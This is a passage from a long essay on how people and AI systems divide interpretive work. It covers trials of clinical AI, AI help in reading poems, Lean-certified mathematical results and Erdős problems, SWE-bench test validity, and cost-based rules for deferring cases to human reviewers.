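Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that AI helps doctors to detect things in images but not to reason through open-ended cases. His conclusion about reasoning is based only on the 2024 trial and looks too pessimistic given the later results. His evidence on detection is stronger. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when radiologists read the images in the standard way. The AI also reduced the reading work by 44 per cent, with no increase in false alarms or in cancers that surfaced between screenings. The trial shows that AI improved the screening, but it cannot show synergy because it did not test AI alone.

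In a lung pathology trial, pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) classifies all 5,264 diagnoses they made with AI. In 477 of them (9.1 per cent), a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. In 32 (0.6 per cent), the reverse happened, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI result.

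The benefit is clear, but 12 in 5,264 doesn't measure how well the pathologists resisted wrong advice, because that also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If it was wrong in 120 cases, it misled them in a tenth of those, but if it was wrong in only 24, it misled them in half. This matters when a laboratory changes its scanner or starts to see different patients, because the AI may then make many more mistakes, and the rate of harm would rise if it had been low only because the AI was rarely wrong.

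Evidence from ordinary clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A program that compared the specialists' notes could not reliably identify which patients had used the chatbot. This suggests the specialists did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a specialist followed a wrong suggestion, since those would hardly change the notes overall.

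Doctors also continue to discount language models. In interviews and tests for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), much of their scepticism came from not being able to see the evidence behind a diagnosis. Some of this caution was sensible. For a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, the model suggested a large infusion of fluid, which can be dangerous for a failing heart.

### Reading poems with AI

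A poem can have several defensible interpretations, unlike a diagnostic case, which has an answer key. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with such reading. The researchers randomly assigned 400 American adults, recruited online, to receive no AI help, one interpretation by GPT-4o, or three.

Everyone read the same three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. For each poem, participants picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice, and an element of style. They explained in two or three sentences what each contributed. Two graders with English degrees decided whether each feature was correct and scored the interpretation and the writing from 1 to 5. Participants rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

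| Average score | No AI | One AI interpretation | Three AI interpretations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (1 to 5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| Writing (1 to 5) | 1.68 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 4.07 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | – |

By this scoring, AI improved people's interpretations, but they remained far worse than those the AI produced alone. One interpretation also increased enjoyment, appreciation of the poem and confidence among people who had never taken a college humanities course. Three interpretations did not increase enjoyment and made the more experienced readers less confident.

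Participants who were offered three interpretations of a poem often looked at only one. One interpretation was already on the screen, and they had to click to see the others. They looked only at the first in 42.1 per cent of cases (one person reading one poem), opened one more in 12.3 per cent, and opened both others in 45.6 per cent. One participant avoided the other interpretations because the AI felt like "a threat that I had to do better than". Razeghi wanted systems to keep other defensible readings in view, but people may not read them even when a system offers them.

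In the group with one interpretation, 15.4 per cent of the answers were exact copies of the AI's. These copies scored 3.56 for interpretation, but the people who submitted them enjoyed the poems less than people who had no AI. Without the copies, the group's average falls from 2.52 to about 2.3, still well above 1.65. Copying therefore accounts for only part of the gain, although this comparison is rough because people chose whether to copy.

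### What a rubric measures

The rubric, or set of marking rules, in the poetry experiment measured whether someone had found a real feature of the poem and explained its effect with some depth. The graders applied it fairly consistently, agreeing on 85 per cent of decisions about whether a feature was correct.

Under the rubric, graders marked the written answer, not the reading that led to it. The AI scored 4 for its interpretation of the phrase "dangerous banks" in Pastan's love poem, and a participant who copied its whole answer received the same good marks. Another participant chose "every scruple" and wrote that love, like the water in the poem, sweeps away doubts as well as objects. The graders gave this answer a 2. Its explanation is plainer, but unlike the copied answer, it shows that the participant had thought about the poem.

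The rubric also left out most of the context. Zhi and colleagues chose tasks that need little background knowledge because graders can score them more consistently. The speaker of Hughes's "Theme for English B" is the only Black student in his class, and a reader might connect the poem with the history of Harlem or with being the only one of her kind in an office. The tasks did not ask for either connection. The AI's score of 4.00 therefore shows that it was much better at short explanations of style, which many readers would have assumed to be a human strength, but not that it understood the poems better in Gadamer's sense, which includes applying them to one's own situation.

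### Explanations, training and delay

An explanation might help people tell good results from bad ones, but it can also make every result more convincing. Suppose a program is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts 60 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 80 per cent of each, which adds 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Her results probably improve, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the context changes and the program is right about only 40 of 100 patients, the same explanations lead her to accept 8 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones.

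This may be why the evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but that result compares them with people working without AI and does not show whether they rejected more mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when a result is hard to check.

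Training in using AI is not a complete remedy either. Sánchez reports that in a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model. All the doctors had this training, so the trial does not show how much worse they would have done without it. Training in the work itself may matter more. In a simulation of decisions about breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among the more experienced trainees. But the study included only 20 trainees, who read written cases rather than images.

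A hospital could also hide the machine's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. She can then compare the two independent opinions, and a disagreement may prompt her to look again. But she may also defend her first answer when the machine is correct. Everett and colleagues tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but neither order clearly beat the AI alone. Delaying the result therefore does not seem enough to make the doctor and the AI together better than either alone.

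Delay may have other benefits when people value the work for its own sake. Zhi and colleagues suggest that a poetry website should wait before offering an interpretation, so readers can first look for their own. They cite a 2025 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people had more original ideas when AI help came later in the task.

The doctor can't learn from any of these measures that the context has changed. If she has recorded an opinion based on the same out-of-date file, it will match the program's result, and she will have no reason to look again.

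### Whether the skill decays

People who rely on machines may lose the ability to check them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

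That fall may not reflect a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues summarise the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. The study also measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which differs somewhat from judging whether a growth the AI points to is real.

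Research on other tools is mixed. Cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. People who read machine results are probably more like the pilots, because noticing that a result no longer fits is more like diagnosing a failure than doing a sum. But cockpit automation rarely provides explanations, and a doctor could also learn from a language model that shows her what she overlooked.

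Margondai and colleagues propose that organisations insert known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. A clinic could use this method to check its own staff. To test whether they notice changes of context, it could also include scores that were right when they were produced, for patients who have since stopped eating.

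## Whether a result checked as correct still needs a human reader

A clinic can count how many planted errors its doctors catch only because somebody already knows the right answers. In mathematics, a program can check an answer that nobody knew before. Once the program accepts a proof, nobody has to search it for faulty steps, so if a human reader is still needed, it must be for something else.

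### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written as code. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof of it. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from those assumptions, unless the kernel has a fault.

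Even when a proof has been checked as correct, the formal statement may not match the theorem people had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. Suppose someone writes it in the proof checker Lean but leaves out "greater than 2". A machine can then disprove the statement in a line or two, because 2 is even and no two primes add up to it. Lean correctly accepts the disproof, but this doesn't show whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

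A definition can hide the same kind of mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of a textbook that defines n as the smallest number for which x + y = n has no solution in the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The book sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

But no such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 always works, so r does not exist either. A function in Lean's library for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark about a number that the textbook did not successfully define.

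Lean's developers have made deliberate cheating hard with Comparator, a checker that requires a submission to prove exactly the trusted statement, without redefining its terms or adding assumptions. But someone has to decide which statement to trust. Lean's reference manual describes a similar check as meaningful "if one believes the formal theorem statement corresponds to its intended informal meanings".

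A Lean proof still saves the reader a great deal of work. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs and a file listing the twelve main formal statements. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, someone checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader also needs the definitions those statements use, but not the proofs.

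### The code and the paper

The reader has more to do if she wants to rely on the written proof as well as the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product of the factors equals −1. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted its code. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but did not support the proof the model had been given.

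They found similar mismatches in work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, and in September 2026 OpenAI argued in a paper that it can. OpenAI reports that its agents took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to produce and verify a Lean version. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

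Relying on the Lean check alone is reasonable for the theorem but not for the paper. In one step, the paper bounds m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate would rely on a step that Lean has not checked.

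Even when a checked statement is faithful to the original problem, a person still has to work out what it means in context. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have established statement C of the official problem, for a fluid that starts at rest. Statement C allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and there must be one here, because a fluid at rest with nothing pushing it stays at rest. So the result would answer the prize question as the organisers wrote it, but a physicist still couldn't conclude from it whether a fluid left to itself can break down.

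Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because deciding whether a text's terms are well defined can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. People don't have a method that works for every text either, so the proof gives no reason to think they would translate ordinary papers better than machines do.

### Problems set by Erdős

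The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and AI systems have recently solved some of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, turned some of the hardest into a test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each stated in the formal language Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. When a problem contained several possible questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit. When a program had written the formal statement, he checked that it matched the original problem.

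In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them through a large release by OpenAI that month.

Bloom had to take care over the statements because one word can have several meanings, each of which gives a different question. Problem 741, which is not in the test, concerns sets of whole numbers and their "density", roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. For some sets this share never settles as one counts higher, and mathematicians then use an upper density and a lower density. An earlier AI agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version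 for lower density remains open. Lean could certify the first two answers, but a person had to decide which of the three questions Erdős was asking.

A proof checker does not look for earlier solutions. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" only because he did not know of a solution. The model's results were useful, but the manager misinterpreted them.

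Reading an accepted proof can reveal more than the theorem alone. Problem 74 concerns networks of points, coloured so that no two joined points match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly f(n) grows, some network needs infinitely many colours even though each part of it with n points needs only two once at most f(n) links are removed. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice for some slowly growing f. The formal theorem establishes only that such an f exists. Adamczewski and Bloom read the argument and found that it seems to work for an f of about log n / log log n, which is considerably more informative.

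While trying to understand another of the five solutions, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proofs are correct but write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

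OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or the company's own audit found it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean is good at catching sign errors and faulty proofs, but it does not check whether a paper cites the right people.

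Mathematicians have read only a small part of the collection closely, and they disagree about what they have read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the texts "AI garbage" and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them, while Hector Pasten found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as an editor. Others were delighted. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers thought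 a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would deserve an instant Fields Medal.

The most clearly accepted solutions so far are those with Lean proofs of statements that people had already vetted, such as those on Epoch's list. The others have received early corrections and much praise, but praise for a claimed result does not amount to a referee's report.

A later result shows how correct theorems can stop being useful. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, holds that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, whatever the method. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof, with a Lean proof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that researchers had built hundreds of papers on the hypothesis. A typical theorem in this field has the form "if the hypothesis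 is true, then no fast method exists for problem A". If the disproof holds up, that theorem is still correct and Lean would still accept its proof, but it no longer gives a reason to think problem A is hard. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among the experts studying the disproof, and have stressed that their involvement does not certify it.

### What mathematics is for

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a very long computer calculation. Thurston thought that the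 controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem and arose because people wanted to understand why it was true.

He also drew on his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few outsiders could absorb. Other mathematicians soon left the field, though many interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent more time explaining how he thought, and more people joined in. His recollections suggest a risk in publishing 722 manuscripts at once, though they cannot prove what drove people away. A student may avoid a subject if she expects a machine to settle its questions before she can learn the methods.

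In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners made Thurston's argument against the AI companies. In a declaration that Bastounis and colleagues quote, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who has long credited his computer as a co-author, takes the opposite view. He has called his colleagues' preference for proofs on paper "human-centric bigotry" and blamed it for slowing mathematics down. On this view, if a machine can prove deep theorems that no person could follow, insisting on human-readable proofs limits mathematics to what suits human brains. People have always relied on theorems they do not understand. For example, an engineer who uses an error bound needs it to be right but may never see its proof.

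Thurston's view is persuasive as an account of why people study pure mathematics, and Zeilberger's as a warning about everyone else who needs theorems. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a machine's proof can be the start of human understanding. Bloom could look for a lattice behind the counterexample only after the machine had produced it. But if Thurston is right, the work is not finished when Lean accepts the code.

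### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are a weaker automatic check than Lean's. Programmers write them to run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing the tests shows that the program behaves correctly on those inputs.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of AI programming, consists of 500 real faults and requests from open-source projects. A model's change, or patch, counts as a solution if it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. Maintainers, who decide which changes become part of a project, would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some of these patches broke other code or did not fully solve the problem, while others worked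 but did not meet the project's standards.

The maintainers' judgements were not perfectly consistent either. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR allowed for this in its estimate of one half. It also cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. The finding therefore shows that passing the tests is not enough, but it does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code.

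Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would have failed.

A careful reader would have noticed both kinds of mistake by comparing the check with its purpose, much as Bloom compared the formal statements with Erdős's questions. Rejecting a patch that passes requires knowing what the project needs beyond the tests, while accepting one that fails requires seeing that the tests check for something nobody asked for.

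Research has no comparable test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are thin evidence, and authors may be especially critical of a machine's attempt at their own question. Still, the results suggest that the main obstacle is now judging which experiments would answer the question, rather than carrying them out.

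### Could machines do the rest of the reading?

Models may also become good at checking whether a statement matches what was intended, searching for earlier work and judging whether code suits a project. In 2025, GPT-5 already did better than a person at searching for earlier work when it found papers that the curator of the Erdős problems had missed.

AI systems have a mixed record of checking whether formal statements match the originals. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper claimed that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had a formal version, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one without a fatal error. The checking systems had apparently approved statements that a knowledgeable reader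 rejected at once.

By October, GPT-6 Astra could do better on at least some cases. When Bastounis and colleagues asked it about the two Navier–Stokes steps, it identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes and cited the relevant pages and lines of code. They checked its answers by hand. They had also told it where to look and that they were worried, which made the task much easier than finding a mismatch in a whole paper. Still, a year earlier this comparison would have required a specialist, and no part of it seems beyond machines. A fair test would mix faithful and unfaithful translations, give the model no hint, and count both false alarms and misses. Hints matter because, in the insurance disputes, a change of wording alone could reverse a model's verdict.

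Fit is harder to test because reviewers disagree about it. If maintainers approve only 68 per cent of patches that their own projects once accepted, no model can match every reviewer. But a model could learn a project's habits from thousands of past reviews and request a decision when two of them conflict. Importance is even less settled. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that, for another of its tests, Epoch ranked problems by asking mathematicians how much a solution would matter. A model might predict their answers well, but the mathematicians would still choose what to work on next, just as the decision about the toy car belonged to the park council.

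### Two reasons to keep a reader

If machines reliably compared every statement with its purpose, searched every library and rejected every patch the maintainers would regret, an engineer who needed a bound could use the machine's result without reading the proof. A company that needed working code could also use it without reading it, though it might still have a duty to have a person answer for the code. In these cases, human readers are needed because machines still fail at these tasks. That need weakens as the failures become rarer, and people can measure how quickly they do.

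A perfect check of a proof, together with a perfect assessment of its novelty and importance, would show a graduate student that there was something worth understanding, but not why three colours are enough. A machine could then help her a great deal by writing a clearer exposition, drawing small examples or answering her questions. She would still have to do the reading, because having a correct proof is not enough to understand it.

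Some work mixes the two reasons. Maintainers often reject working code because it is hard to follow and they expect to have to change it later. If agents made all the later changes, maintainers would need to follow much less of the code. They would then have to decide how much of their own software they wanted to understand, knowing that its purpose might change in a way that no existing test would detect.

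## How to divide the work between machines and people

A software maintainer might let agents change the code but decide for herself what the software is for. The comparative-advantage view extends this division of work to the interpretation of every kind of machine result. Interpretation involves many smaller tasks, and on this view people and machines should each take the ones they do relatively better.

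"Relatively" matters because the best person for a task may have something more useful to do. Suppose a doctor makes 4 errors in every 100 scores she checks, while the software makes 5. In an hour she can check 30 scores, which would prevent 0.3 errors on average, or talk to four patients. If she usually learns a fact as important as the fast from those conversations, she should leave the scores to the software, even though she is more accurate.

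Economists since David Ricardo have used this reasoning to explain why a country can gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself. It also suggests that people would still have work if machines did everything better, as long as machines were scarce. But a clinic can cheaply run a second copy of its software, so it doesn't have to choose which task the software will do. Once a machine does a task both better and more cheaply, the argument gives little reason to leave that task to a person.

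### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate prediction from judgement. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. Judgement means working out what each possible outcome is worth, which is a narrower sense than Kant's or Smith's. In their account, machines make prediction cheap and people supply the judgement.

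Suppose software correctly predicts that a patient has a 5 per cent chance of a kidney disorder, and she can spend the night in hospital or go home to her child. On a single scale, she rates going home with the disorder as a loss of 1,000 and a night away from her child as a loss of 30. Going home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than 30, so she should stay. If the software correctly predicts the same risk for another patient, who differs only in rating the night away as a loss of 80, that patient should go home.

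Agrawal and his co-authors argue that this kind of judgement becomes more valuable when predictions are easier to get. A clinic with no risk figures might give everyone the same advice. Once it has a figure for each patient, it has a reason to ask what burden the night would place on her.

The division is harder to maintain when machines also estimate what people value. Agrawal and his co-authors recognized that a machine could learn to do this if people make the same sort of choice often enough. If 500 patients have already chosen between the ward and home, software could predict how the next patient will weigh the two. For some questions, such as whether a patient would like a shorter wait, a prediction is enough and nobody needs to ask each patient.

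But an estimate of what people value is also a machine result, and it can go out of date. Suppose the hospital begins to let children sleep on the ward. Many patients who would have gone home last year would now stay, but software trained on last year's choices will predict that they want to leave. So the split leaves less to people than it first appears to. It leaves them the cases where values have changed or not yet formed, and the choices that, like the park council's, count only because a particular person or body made them.

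### A record of doing better together

A patient usually has to decide whether to accept a diagnosis before anyone knows if it is right. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that a record of complementarity can help her. Complementarity is their term for a doctor and software doing better together than either does alone. Such a record is evidence that the two together form a reliable process, one that usually gets diagnoses right, and this gives her a reason to accept their latest diagnosis.

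Ferrario and his co-authors do not claim that synergy is necessary for reliability. If the software never made a mistake, a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable, but the two together could not outperform the software. Synergy is not sufficient either. A doctor and a program that are each right 30 per cent of the time alone and 40 per cent together have achieved synergy, but patients should not trust them. The co-authors therefore also want tests under the intended conditions, trained users and somebody who monitors the results, among other evidence. They want researchers to report how large the gain was and how much effort it took.

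This is a better use of synergy than treating it as a goal in itself, but the evidence depends on the conditions in which it was collected. Ferrario and colleagues define the process by a fixed task, AI system and way of working together. If the clinic updates its software in March, the record up to February describes a different process. The researchers count a record as strong evidence only if the gain has lasted through updates and foreseeable changes in the cases, and many clinics would not yet know whether theirs has.

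### When to send a case to a person

Deferral is a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A simple version compares two expected losses. Let q be the machine's error rate on cases like this one, r the reviewer's error rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a review. If the machine decides, the expected loss is qL. If a person reviews the case and decides, it is rL + c. The system should send the case to the person when

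qL > rL + c, or (q − r)L > c.

Suppose an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 20. A context change then makes the cases harder for both the machine and the reviewer, but the machine's performance drops more.

| | Error rates | Loss if the machine decides | Loss if a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | q = 0.05, r = 0.04 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| After the change | q = 0.15, r = 0.08 | 150 | 80 + 20 = 100 |

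The machine should keep the case before the change and send it to the person afterwards. But if the machine has not detected the change and still reports an error rate of 0.05, the rule never favors a review, so the machine keeps the case. The expected loss is then 150 per case instead of 100, or 50,000 more over 1,000 such cases.

The other quantities can also be wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has the same error rate as the machine, so q − r is zero and the clinic gains nothing from the 20 it pays. L is a judgement about what an error would cost, and it can change while both error rates stay the same. If a surgeon schedules an operation and an error would now cost 3,000, the original gap of 0.01 is worth 30, which is more than the 20 for the review, so the clinic should pay for it.

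Developers often train a system to defer by giving it past cases with both the machine's answers and people's. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained models that took into account both their own uncertainty and how well the person would do on a case. A system trained this way learns q and r from past cases, so it has the same weakness as the simple rule when conditions change.

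Later researchers have addressed parts of this problem. Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues, in *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), designed a system that can adjust to a new reviewer after seeing a few of that person's decisions. Shalmali Joshi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez studied medical treatment that unfolds over time, in *Learning-to-Defer for Sequential Medical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Their system compares deferring now with waiting another step, and adapts as patients' responses to treatment change. In their tests, this gave a better balance between patients' outcomes and the number of cases sent to a doctor. However, the system relies on a model of how patients change. If a change doesn't affect the model or its data, just as the new walking test didn't affect the claimants' files, nothing prompts the system to defer more often.

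### Checking a random sample

The clinic can guard against an outdated error rate by having people review a random sample of cases, whatever the deferral rule recommends. In a sample of 100, they should find about 5 machine errors if the rate is still 0.05 and about 15 if it has risen to 0.15. If the clinic investigates whenever they find 10 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time and miss the change about 6 per cent of the time.

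At 20 a review, the sample costs 2,000. After the change, each case that the machine wrongly keeps costs an extra 50, so the sample recovers its cost if it reveals the change at least 40 such cases sooner. The clinic also needs later test results, or a second opinion where the reviewer and the machine disagree, because the reviewer makes mistakes too. The sample does not directly help patients outside it. It is most useful for keeping the deferral rule's figures current.

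### The limit of choosing between two answers

Even a rule with perfect information can only choose between the answers available. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the doctor was right about 70, the program was right about 80, and both were wrong about 6. A rule that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right about 94. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that, in general, choosing one of the two answers in each case can never beat a benchmark that takes the better answer every time.

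This is a much stricter test than synergy, which in the example requires only that more than 80 answers be right. So the theorem still allows deferral to help considerably, but it shows that further gains require an answer that neither side gave alone.

For some questions, averaging the doctor's estimate with the program's is enough. If the doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, the program expects 20 and the patient stays for 16, the average of 15 is closer than either estimate. But averaging cannot improve on the better estimate of the chance that a patient has a disorder. She either has it or does not, so the truth is 1 or 0, and whichever estimate is closer to the truth is also closer than the average. If the doctor says 0.3 and the program says 0.2, phoning the patient can improve on both estimates, because what she says may move the chance to 0.02.

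### Observing and interpreting

An organisation can have a machine do the early stages of every case and a person do the later ones, rather than assigning whole cases to one or the other. Arakawa and Yakura (2022), in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication*, describe software for executive coaches, who advise managers in private conversations. They first tried programs that labelled the client's emotions and picked out important remarks. Coaches began to ignore the programs once the results contradicted their own observations. Crossed arms, for example, may mean that a client is defensive or just thinking hard.

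Their next system, REsCUE, learns how a client usually moves and sits during the session, then shows the coach moments that depart from the pattern beside typical ones. It does not label the moments, so the coach decides what they mean. Most flagged moments, such as the client taking a diary out of a briefcase, mean little, but an expert occasionally sees a reason for the timing. This division suits coaches because they were already good at interpreting such cues but were afraid of missing them while thinking about the next question.

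Arakawa and Yakura report that experiments supported this design and that coaches use it in practice. Coaches' approval of the tool does not show that they interpret their clients correctly. The software flags unusual moments, so it can also miss anything that stays constant, such as a client's tension throughout a session.

Dividing the work by stage also requires giving the person enough time to act. Arakawa and Yakura mention the "pull up" alarm that sounds in the cockpit when a plane is about to fly into the ground. Pilots often perform worse just after such an alarm, so a newer kind of system takes control if the pilot does not respond. People would have to decide beforehand what the alarm should mean, as the clinic manager did when she chose 0.15.

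### Making sense of a Wikipedia discussion

Cho and colleagues propose a more detailed division of work, by stage, for long group discussions. They start from Pirolli and Card's model for intelligence analysts, in which an analyst searches for material, extracts what is useful, arranges it, builds a case and presents it to others. She may have to return to an earlier stage when the audience asks questions.

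In the Wikipedia version, the system supports the early stages by extracting items from the discussion, ranking them by importance, connecting related ones and presenting the result. Ranking and connecting can repeat, because a new connection may make an item more important. People build the case and tell the story.

Suppose editors are debating whether a local band deserves an article, and one writes that the band fails the notability guideline. The system would extract the argument, the guideline and the editor's name. It would also need information about how editors usually apply the guideline to local bands, the editor's standing, and music. These six kinds of information are based on what experienced editors paid attention to when they read discussions. Cho and colleagues suggest that for the guideline alone, a system may need the written text, each editor's understanding of it and the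 understanding the group eventually acted on.

The division is less clear than the list of stages suggests, because ranking already affects which case a person can build. Cho and colleagues warn that the system may keep a contribution because it is easy to process rather than because it matters, and that dropping minority views can make a group seem to agree when it does not. They want every summary to link to the original discussion and give a reason for its selection. These are sensible precautions, but the paper presents a model and does not test whether newcomers who use such a system understand discussions better. A newcomer who reads a five-year-old discussion would also need to know whether editors still apply the guideline the same way.

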